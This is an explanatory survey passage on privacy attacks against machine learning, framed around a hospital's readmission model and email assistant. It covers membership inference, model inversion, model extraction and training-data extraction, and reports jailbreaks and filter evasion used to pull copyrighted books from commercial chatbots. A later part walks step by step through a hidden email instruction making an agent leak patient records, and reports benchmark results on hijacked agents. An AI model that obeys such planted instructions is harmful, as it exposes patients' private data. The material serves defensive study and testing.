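The analyst trains 64 shadow models with the patient's record and 64 without it. The models trained without her record predict an average readmission probability of 0.55, and those trained with it predict 0.80. The conversion in step 2 turns these into 0.20 and 1.39. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for both groups.

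The hospital's model returns 0.83, which converts to 1.59. This is 0.4 standard deviations above the "in" average and 2.8 above the "out" average, so this output is about 43 times as likely if she was in the training data as if she was not. Only about 0.3% of models trained without her would return a probability that high. An analyst who accepts a 1% FPR would therefore call her a member, but one who accepts at most 0.1% would not. The probability that she was a member rises to about 98% if it was one half beforehand, but only to about 4% if it was one in a thousand.

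The model also returns 0.83 for a man with a common heart condition whom the hospital readmitted. For him, the "out" models average 0.80 and the "in" models 0.82. The output is only 1.07 times as likely if he was a member as if he was not, so the analyst learns almost nothing about his membership.

Most patients in a real readmission model's training data probably resemble the man, because the attack by Shokri and colleagues did no better than chance against models with two possible answers. But those results are averages from a weaker attack, so the hospital's testers would still need to check individually for patients like the woman.

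### Model inversion and attribute inference

An attacker who already knows that someone was a patient may instead want to infer a missing detail about them, which is called attribute inference. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used model inversion to do this, working backwards from a model's output to one of its inputs.

Fredrikson and colleagues targeted a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The proper dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes. They trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients from an international study and kept 853 others for testing. The attacker can query the model and knows the patient's stable dose y, some background such as age, race, height and weight, and how common each characteristic is among patients generally. The attacker also knows how large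 the model's errors tend to be.

The attacker lists every possible patient record x that fits the known facts, including every version of the unknown gene. For each record, the attacker asks the model for the dose f(x). Each gene variant g then gets the score

score(g) = sum, over all records x with variant g, of π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × …

Here π(y, f(x)) is high when the true dose y is plausible given the model's prediction f(x), and each p is the frequency of one characteristic. The attacker picks the variant with the highest score.

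The attack identified the variant of one gene with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for guessing without the model. A regression trained specifically to predict that gene was only about 5 percentage points more accurate. The attack was also about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients.

A year later, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, extended inversion to other models, including face recognisers, by using the confidence values that accompany predictions. An attacker can sometimes produce a recognisable image of a person's face by choosing someone the model can recognise and searching for an image that the model assigns to that person with a probability near 1.

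Shokri and colleagues objected that model inversion produces an average of the features that characterise a class, which matches no training photograph. The result looks like a person only because each class in a face recogniser contains photographs of one person. When the team inverted a CIFAR-10 model, whose classes include airplanes and cats, the images were unrecognisable. Inverting the readmission model would similarly give the features of a typical high-risk patient.

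They had a related objection to the warfarin attack. They argued that the link between the gene and the dose is a fact about human biology, so the model reveals nearly as much about patients who were never in the data. Removing a patient's record would hardly protect them, and no useful model can avoid revealing such facts. This seems to explain correctly where the leak comes from, and it explains why Shokri and colleagues preferred to measure membership. But it is less reassuring for the patient, because the attacker has still guessed their genotype.

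Yeom and colleagues separated the two effects by subtracting the attack's accuracy on the general population from its accuracy on members. On warfarin data from the same study, this difference, called the attack's advantage, was sizeable and grew as the model overfitted more, but it stayed below the advantage of membership inference. They also tried to infer whether a Netflix user had rated a certain film, but none of their attacks worked well.

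They also proved that anyone with this kind of advantage can use it for membership inference. The attacker guesses the missing attribute and answers "member" if the guess is correct, which gives exactly the same advantage. A red team that can rule out membership inference has therefore ruled out attribute leaks that are specific to the training data, but not inversion in general. Someone who finds a printed readmission score of 0.83 and knows everything about the patient except whether they have an addiction can submit both versions of the record and see which one returns 0.83. This works whether or not the patient's record was in the training data.

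### What private training costs

Fredrikson and colleagues also trained warfarin models with differential privacy and estimated the medical consequences in simulated clinical trials. When ε was 1 or less, the attacker could no longer predict the gene accurately. But when ε was 5 or less, the risk of death, stroke or bleeding rose significantly, to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard care, in which every patient starts on the same dose. Larger values of ε gave useful doses but did not protect the gene, and the researchers found no value that did both.

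That result is more a warning about small medical datasets than an estimate of how added noise would affect every classifier. Fredrikson and colleagues used methods from 2014 and data from fewer than 3,000 patients. With more patients, each one has less influence on the model, so the same ε usually requires less added noise.

Blocking LiRA may also require less noise than protecting the gene. Carlini and colleagues report preliminary evidence that differential privacy might stop their attack at low false positive rates even when ε is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, though a better attack could still succeed.

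Regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values during training, can weaken an attack without making the model less accurate. On the Texas records, a moderate amount lowered the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' attack from 83% to 66%, while the model's accuracy on new patients rose from 55% to 56%. A stronger setting lowered the attack's accuracy to 52%, close to guessing, but the model's accuracy fell to 35%. They tested these settings only against their own attack, so a hospital would need to repeat the test with LiRA.

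### Property inference

*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese et al., 2013) describes a property inference attack. It assumes that the attacker has the complete classifier, for example because it came inside a program that the attacker can take apart. The attacker builds many training sets, some with the property of interest and some without it, and trains a classifier on each. The attacker then trains another model, the meta-classifier, to predict from a classifier's parameters whether its training set had the property, and applies the meta-classifier to the target.

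Ateniese and colleagues could use a model's internal structure to infer facts about its training data, such as which language the speakers in a speech dataset used. The attacker might train some models on patient data in which 5% have an addiction and others on data in which 20% do, then find out which group the hospital's readmission model resembles.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that such attacks pose no significant privacy risk because they reveal nothing about a particular person. It makes an exception for federated learning, where one participant in the shared training may be a phone that holds only its owner's health measurements. A property of that phone's data is a fact about the owner. The argument is convincing for individual privacy in a large hospital, but the hospital might still want to keep the addiction figure confidential. The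 smaller the group behind a model, the more a property of the group reveals about each member.

### Model extraction

To copy a simple model, an attacker may need little more than school algebra. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr and colleagues, demonstrated attacks on the commercial services of BigML and Amazon. Their equation-solving attack works on models with a logistic output layer. If the readmission model were a logistic regression with 20 numerical inputs, its output p would satisfy

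ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The attacker chooses the x values and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation for the 21 unknown parameters. Twenty-one suitable queries would recover the whole model if p came with enough decimal places. If p were rounded to two decimal places, such as 0.83, the attacker would get only an approximate copy but could improve it with more queries. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests on the inputs, Tramèr and colleagues used a separate path-finding attack.

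Returning only "high" or "low" makes a model harder to copy, but an attacker can still choose records, collect the labels and train a new model on them. Tramèr and colleagues found this approach less effective but still potentially harmful. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that their later attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

Kernel logistic regression models store a small number of actual training records in their parameters, so a copy of a model trained on patient data can expose patients directly. Shokri and colleagues point out that this does not extend to most other models, and that the evidence was that extracted handwritten digits looked like training digits. The resemblance is weak evidence because handwritten examples of the same digit all look alike.

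Vassilev and colleagues describe queries against commercial language models that recovered only part of each model. Similar algebra works on a language model's last step, which multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. An attacker who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of the list and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix. The earlier layers are not linear, so this method cannot recover them. An attacker could thus copy a simple readmission model in full but recover only the last layer of the email assistant's language model.

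### What the attacker has to know

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* notes that membership inference attacks work nearly as well without access to a model's parameters (black-box) as with it (white-box), because a record's final loss is the best single sign of membership. Nearly all of these experiments, however, give the attacker a good deal of other information.

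Membership inference requires the attacker to have the person's record. An insurer might have most of that record from its claims, but a curious neighbour would not. The attack on the warfarin model requires the patient's stable dose, which would normally be in their medical file.

LiRA and the original shadow-model attack also require data similar to the target's training data. In their main experiments, Carlini and colleagues drew the training sets of the shadow models and the target from the same pool, so some images appeared in both. The attack worked equally well when they repeated it with no overlap, but its TPR at low false positive rates fell when the shadow models trained on photographs from a different source. Wrong guesses about the target's design had less effect. Against one network, using shadow models with a different number of layers reduced the TPR from 5% to 4%.

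Shokri and colleagues tested attackers with poorer data. On records of places people had visited, precision fell from 68% to 67% when they randomised 10% of the features in the attacker's data, and to 61% when they randomised 20%. They also tested an attacker with no data, who altered random shopping records until the target model classified them confidently. Each usable record took 156 queries on average. This attack's precision was 90%, compared with 94% for an attacker with real data, but it found only 53% of members instead of 99%.

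That attacker did worst on the rarest types of shopper. For a few types, each making up less than 0.6% of the training data, precision was below 10% because the attacker could not produce realistic examples. If the same holds for hospital records, an outsider with no medical data would struggle to identify patients with rare conditions. An analyst at a neighbouring hospital, with similar patients and perhaps the same software, would not have that difficulty.

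## Experiments on what generative models repeat from their training data

The readmission model returns one number, so an attacker can only use it to infer something about a patient whose record they mostly have already. A language model returns text, so if it has memorised a discharge letter, it can output the letter itself, even to someone who did not know the patient existed. Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, relate this to training, in which a generative model learns to produce data like the examples it is given.

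A language model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. For some passages in its training data, it learns to give the correct next token a high probability at every step. When it is given the opening words of such a passage, its most likely continuation is the rest of the passage.

### How researchers measure extraction

The usual test takes 100 tokens of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50. *Verbatim* extraction requires an exact match, the criterion in most earlier work according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *Near-verbatim* extraction allows a few differences, for example up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. An exact-match test would miss a patient's letter reproduced with one comma missing.

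*Probabilistic* extraction measures how likely the model is to produce the passage, since chatbots normally choose each token partly at random. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of only about 0.5%. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this figure without generating any text.

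Suppose the hospital trained its email assistant on old letters, and a certain opening makes it reproduce one patient's passage in 1% of samples. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt has a 1% chance of leaking training data each time it is sent, sending it 230 times gives a 90% chance of at least one leak, assuming the attempts are independent. A tester who tried the prompt once would probably report no leak, but a program could send it 230 times in minutes.

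A match between a model's output and its training data does not prove memorisation if the model could have guessed the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the same test would flag about 1.84% of passages outside that data. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore no better than guessing. With 50 tokens, about 38 words, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one supposedly unseen passage that matched was in fact in the training data.

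Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically extract from it. They scored passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly published model from Meta, and used a newer novel by the same author as a baseline for how well the model could guess. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the other memorised passages were so improbable that extracting them would take more attempts than any computer could make.

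### Early extractions

In the early demonstrations, Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on LiRA, and others generated a large amount of text from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had published, without starting from known passages. They ranked the samples by the model's confidence in them, for example by comparing that confidence with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the same text, and then checked the most suspicious ones. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this kind of attack recovered hundreds of exact training sequences, some rare and sensitive.

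Unlike GPT-2, which continued whatever text it received, ChatGPT had been trained to hold a conversation and tended not to complete passages. In 2023 Milad Nasr and others found that a repetitive prompt could still make ChatGPT produce training text unrelated to the prompt. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they compared ChatGPT's output with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used, looking for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting books from production language models* that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

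In 2023, researchers including Carlini and Nasr extracted training images from diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears, guided by a written description. The researchers gave the models captions from the training data, generated many pictures for each caption, and looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture. Some of these pictures were near-copies of training photographs, including portraits of named people. Most of the copied images had appeared many times in the training data. A copy can differ slightly from the original in every pixel, so the researchers had to measure visual distance instead of looking for an exact match.

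### Whole books in openly published models

A model can have memorized almost all of one work even if its average memorization over random passages is low. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, used 50 tokens as the prompt at each position and calculated the probability that the model would generate the next 50. They measured coverage, the share of the book that lay in at least one passage above a chosen probability.

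| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*: coverage at p ≥ 1% | Same book: coverage at p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*: coverage at p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Both books were in the training data of all three models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from the same collection of nearly 200,000 books, but practically all of *1984*. For most of the 200 books, its coverage was below 2%. A developer citing the low average and an author citing *Harry Potter* may both be right, but other authors can't infer much about their own books from either figure.

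The coverage figures come from prompts that already contain text from the book, so they don't show whether a person without the book could obtain its text. To test that, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it reproduced nearly the whole book. This required control over how the program selected each token, which users of a commercial service usually don't have.

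They also ran the test on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places, no passage came close to their minimum probability of 0.1%. This makes it very unlikely that the high coverage of *Harry Potter* came from good guessing.

### Books in commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots have refusals and filters that a downloaded model may lack. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. The researchers counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

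| System | Share of book recovered | Longest block | Cost of continuation requests | Jailbreak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Each row is a single run, with settings the researchers chose for that system because they worked well, so the results are not a ranking of the four systems. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, which may reflect how it refuses more than how much it has memorised. When the researchers started again at later chapters and retried after refusals, requests that GPT-4.1 had refused earlier sometimes succeeded.

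*Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text, although the researchers had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems had finished training. The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, but the method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

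### What increases memorisation

Model size and repetition in the training data are the best-established causes of memorisation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* summarises earlier work in which extraction rose consistently with both. The pattern is less reliable for an individual document. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that slightly more of *Sandman Slim* could be extracted with a probability of 50% or more from Pythia 12B than from Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly six times as large.

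Repetition may also be a poor guide to which personal details leak. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In a small Llama model, how often a personal detail appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in whether the researchers could extract it. Details in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times as large. A hospital that checked only the most repeated phrases in its training data could therefore miss details its assistant had memorised.

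A longer prompt can extract more of the text a model has already memorized. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 25 to as many as 800 tokens, they could extract more of several books, although the gains levelled off. This could matter for the email assistant because messages often quote a long thread. If an old message was in the training data, a reply that quotes half of it gives the model a much stronger cue than a reply that quotes only its opening line.

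Fine-tuning can make a model memorize new data and can also make it repeat data it memorized earlier. *Unintended Memorization* measured memorization of details from the fine-tuning data. Nasr and others fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's ordinary service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles in its earlier training data.

Researchers disagree about how much training text fine-tuning can make a model repeat. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They report that, when given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

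Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and that the long passages are genuine, but rejects Liu and colleagues' figure of 85–90% coverage. Their measure counts any run of five or more words that matches the book anywhere, and it combines matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The summaries also supply names, events and sometimes exact phrases, which a capable model could reassemble into short matches. In 24 of the 243 results, Liu and colleagues claim coverage of 20–51% even though the model produced no passage longer than 20 words from the excerpt being tested.

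Cooper has published competing measurements, but a breakdown in one version of Liu and colleagues' own paper supports much of the criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as covered were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. The same breakdown contains the best evidence for their claim. For GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, far too much to explain by chance or by the summaries.

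That version also describes controls that compare the test books with unrelated books and the text generated for them. These controls can estimate how often short phrases match by accident, but they cannot easily show how many matches come from the summaries, because the prompts for an unrelated book describe a different plot. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Until someone does this, the evidence shows that fine-tuning can release long passages from some books, but not that it releases nearly all of them.

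### Membership inference on language models

An attacker may only want to know whether a text was in the training data. The attacker can use LiRA to find this out for a small classifier, but must train many comparable models, which would be extremely expensive for a modern language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA on language models small enough to train in large numbers. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from the web.

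The researchers mainly report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When they trained each model once through an amount of text suited to its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model had an AUC of 0.553.

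One reason is that training once on a single passage among millions changes a model very little. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Ten passes over a full dataset raised the AUC for another model from 0.573 to 0.797. Chance also affected the results. For many passages, the probability that the attack would recognise them as members was close to one half, and a different training order could change the outcome. Passages used late in training were easier to detect, probably because less subsequent training had weakened their effect on the model.

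Membership inference works better when a model is trained on a small dataset with repeated passes. It is therefore more likely to work against a model that a hospital fine-tunes several times over on a few thousand letters than against one trained once on web data. The low averages for web-trained models are not good evidence that the hospital's letters are safe.

An attack can identify a passage as training data even when the model is very unlikely to repeat it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA most strongly identified as members of one model's training data. Of these, 713 really were members, compared with about half in the whole collection. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extraction per attempt, so a 90% chance of success would have taken more than 230,000 attempts. A red team therefore learns little about what a model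 will repeat by testing only for membership, and it can miss membership leaks if it tests only for extraction.

### Whether a test can prove that a text was used

An author or patient who wants to prove that a developer trained on their text has to show how often the same test would wrongly flag text that the developer didn't use. Several earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models, but they treated text from before a model's training cutoff as members (text in the training data) and later text as non-members. Hayes and colleagues explain that this is misleading because newer text differs in topics and wording, so an attack can score well by recognising the text's age. When members and non-members come from the same source and period, the attacks that need less compute often do little better than guessing.

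Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that extraction can still provide proof if the tester compares the text with suitable controls. They take N texts that the model cannot have seen, score them in the same way as the disputed text, and calculate

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 control texts scores as high as the disputed text, the p-value is 0.001. Investigators who accuse a developer only at this level would do so wrongly for at most one in a thousand comparable texts that the developer did not train on. This guarantee holds only if the controls are texts that could just as well have been the disputed one.

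Their own controls are newer Wikipedia entries and newer books, so the objection about dates applies to them too. The objection matters less for a long exact match, because a change in topics or style might move an AUC from 0.5 to 0.8 but would hardly make a 50-token passage many billions of times more likely. It is much stronger for short matches or small differences in score.

Other researchers argue that extraction proves little because models can complete a text word for word even when it was not in their training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that those experiments overlooked near-copies in the data, and they count training on a near-copy as training on the text. That seems fair if the question is whether the model learned the text, but a court may also want to know where the developer got the text. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that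 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, they extracted Bible verses and part of a Barack Obama speech that one such book quotes. The model had almost certainly learned these passages elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues tried to determine where their extracted passages came from by searching two large collections of web text. About 61% of the passages were in neither, while 80 of the 81 books were in known pirate collections. This is good circumstantial evidence that developers trained on complete books, though other copies of the passages could exist. A failed extraction does not show that a developer left a text out of training, since a model can train on a text without memorising it.

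### Copyrighted books and personal data

Most recent work studies books because of lawsuits, and its results do not apply directly to privacy. Famous books appear on the web in many copies and quotations, whereas a patient's letter may appear only once. The recovery of 95.8% of *Harry Potter* is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will reproduce a private letter.

The amount of repeated text that counts as harm also differs between privacy and copyright. For a patient, one telephone number or diagnosis can be enough. In copyright disputes, one issue is whether the output could replace the original on the market. Cooper estimates that Liu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000, and they produced scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. According to Ahmed and colleagues, judges in two US cases noted that the authors who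 sued had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs, while a German court found that both the outputs and the memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

A telephone number is far shorter than the 50 tokens that researchers use to rule out coincidence, so the standard test for books would miss it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model may produce a personal detail: after the exact words that preceded it in training, in answer to a question about the person, or in answer to a general request, such as one for some telephone numbers. The general request is the most worrying because the attacker needs to know nothing about the victim.

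*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested something close to a general request by sending a blank email header 5,000 times to GPT-J-6B, an openly published model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that appeared in the Enron emails. The researchers checked each address against the training data because a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one. Even this check may overstate memorisation, since a model that has learned a company's address format can construct a correct address from a common name, though whether an address was memorised or constructed may matter little to its owner.

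Later training does not reliably remove personal data that a model has memorized. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studied a language model that fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned the model on Enron emails, then trained it to follow instructions. After this second step, they could still extract most of the personal data they had extracted before it.

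### Deduplication and output filters

Repetition encourages memorisation, so developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicate passages before training. However, exact matching misses copies with small changes, and removing one copy of a book does not remove the quotations from it on other sites. Deduplication also cannot protect text that appears only once, such as a letter, and Feldman's theorem suggests that an accurate model may need to memorise some unique examples.

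An output filter compares generated text with a list of protected works and blocks matches. Ahmed and colleagues encountered one in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to a notice about reciting copyrighted material. They still recovered most of *Harry Potter* by changing their requests and settings. Filtering private data is harder, because the filter would need a list of every patient's details and would have to allow those same details in legitimate replies.

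Filters and refusals also don't remove memorized text from the model. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after it was trained to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The earlier version reproduced far more text from books, but fine-tuning the later version on Murakami's novels closed most of the gap. Anyone who can fine-tune a model, or download it and run it without a filter, can get past these protections.

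### Language models with private training

Differential privacy is applied during training and protects better against extraction than against membership inference. Suppose one training letter contains a random ten-digit patient number. A model that never saw the letter has a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing that number in a single guess. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, training on the letter can multiply this chance by at most e^ε. At ε = 8, the chance is at most about 3 in 10 million, although the same ε allows almost perfect membership inference at a 1% false positive rate.

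If the guarantee covers each training passage separately and ten passages contain the same number, the multiplier rises from e^ε to e^(10ε). Even at ε = 2, this raises the limit on the chance of producing the number to about 5%. Hospital letters often repeat patients' details, so a hospital would need a guarantee that covers all of a patient's letters together.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model released in 2025, with differential privacy from the start. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with pieces of its training data. The privacy guarantee covers individual passages, so a fact that appears in many of them is less well protected. The model is also less capable than ordinary models of its size, because private training adds noise and limits how much the model can learn from any one passage. If a hospital then fine-tuned VaultGemma on its own letters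 by ordinary methods, Google's guarantee would not cover those letters.

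## Experiments on personal data that generative systems read or infer in use

A hospital's email assistant can leak a patient's letter even if its language model never trained on patient letters, because the model receives the letter from the inbox as input. Deduplicating the training data and using private training therefore don't protect the letter.

### How an injected email carries data out

Suppose a stranger sends the clinician a question about visiting hours. The message also contains text, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that tells the assistant to find a certain patient's test results and send them to an outside address. If the attack works, it goes like this:

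1. The clinician asks the assistant to deal with the morning's messages.
2. The assistant opens the stranger's email, and its text joins the system prompt and the clinician's request in the model's input.
3. The model continues from all of this text. It has learned to follow instructions, so it may respond to the hidden text with a request to the search tool for the test results.
4. The search tool returns the results, which also join the input.
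5. The model writes a request to the email tool, with the results in the message and the outside address as the recipient.
6. The software around the model sends the email, because the assistant has permission to send email.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, attributes agent hijacking to the mixing of instructions and data in the model's input. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the two to the database separately, but current language models generally have no equivalent. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email, but the email still enters the same input as the user's instructions.

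No equivalent attack works on the readmission model, because a false record can change its score but cannot make it look up another patient or send a message.

### Why the leak needs three conditions

The leak requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. An assistant that answers questions about visiting hours without access to records has nothing confidential to send. If an assistant reads only text the hospital wrote, a stranger has nowhere to put the instruction. If it can only save drafts, the test results stay inside the hospital until a clinician sends them.

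Removing one condition prevents this kind of leak, but an injection could still cause an assistant with no way to send data out to summarise a message wrongly or delete it.

One easily overlooked leak is through web addresses, which can carry data to the server that hosts the page. An assistant that can open any web page can therefore leak information without sending an email. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested this with a small open model that fetched web pages containing hidden instructions. When the first page it opened contained the instructions, the model contacted the attacker's server in about 88% of runs. It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the hidden instructions caused the requests. The rate comes from one small model and is weak evidence about commercial assistants.

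### Testing agents with planted instructions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated workplace for testing agents, which several later projects extended. It has four environments: an office suite with email, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker's goals, such as obtaining a security code. The researchers paired every task with every goal in the same environment, so the office suite's 40 tasks and 6 goals make 240 test cases. The four environments together have 629.

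In each case, the agent encounters the attacker's text while doing the user's task. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use another language model to simulate the environment or judge the results, because an injection could fool that model too.

A general-purpose attack message worked against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the user and the model by their correct names. Using the wrong name for the user roughly halved the success rate. Attacks worked 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. They never worked for one travel goal that required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal information, because the agent often did only one of the two.

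Some of AgentDojo's test cases are faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which the attacker's text replaces the bill that the agent has to pay, so the agent cannot finish the task even if it resists the attack. Such cases make agents look less useful under attack than they are.

### Attackers who adapt and try again

In January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used a sample of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop new attacks and tested them on other office tasks, where the strongest worked in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not designed them for.

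The 11% figure was accurate for the old attacks but a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do. A hospital that tests its assistant only with published prompt injections could misjudge the risk in the same way.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the 80% average suggests that some attacks nearly always fail, even when repeated. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because a rare theft of many files can do more harm than a frequent harmless email.

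In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on the most secure of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In these simulations, some of the hijacked agents sent out users' login credentials. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates. The DeepSeek rate would be 12% if the US rate were 1%, and 60% if the US rate were 5%.

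### Results on newer models

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers gave the agents 40 tasks, such as fixing a program, and planted instructions in files and other material the agents would read. Of the 56 attacks, 11 aimed to steal data such as passwords, and the rest aimed at sabotage or control of the machine. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the models. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures cover all the attacks, not just those aimed at stealing data.

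Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut its runs short. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack, and it often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in that task. A clinician whose assistant behaved this way would see a proper reply and have little reason to suspect a leak.

The software around the model also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models and tasks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% worked again. Some of this drop is probably due to chance, since an attack that succeeded once might fail on a second attempt even in the original software. Still, a hospital should test its whole assistant, because the model's published score may not apply to it.

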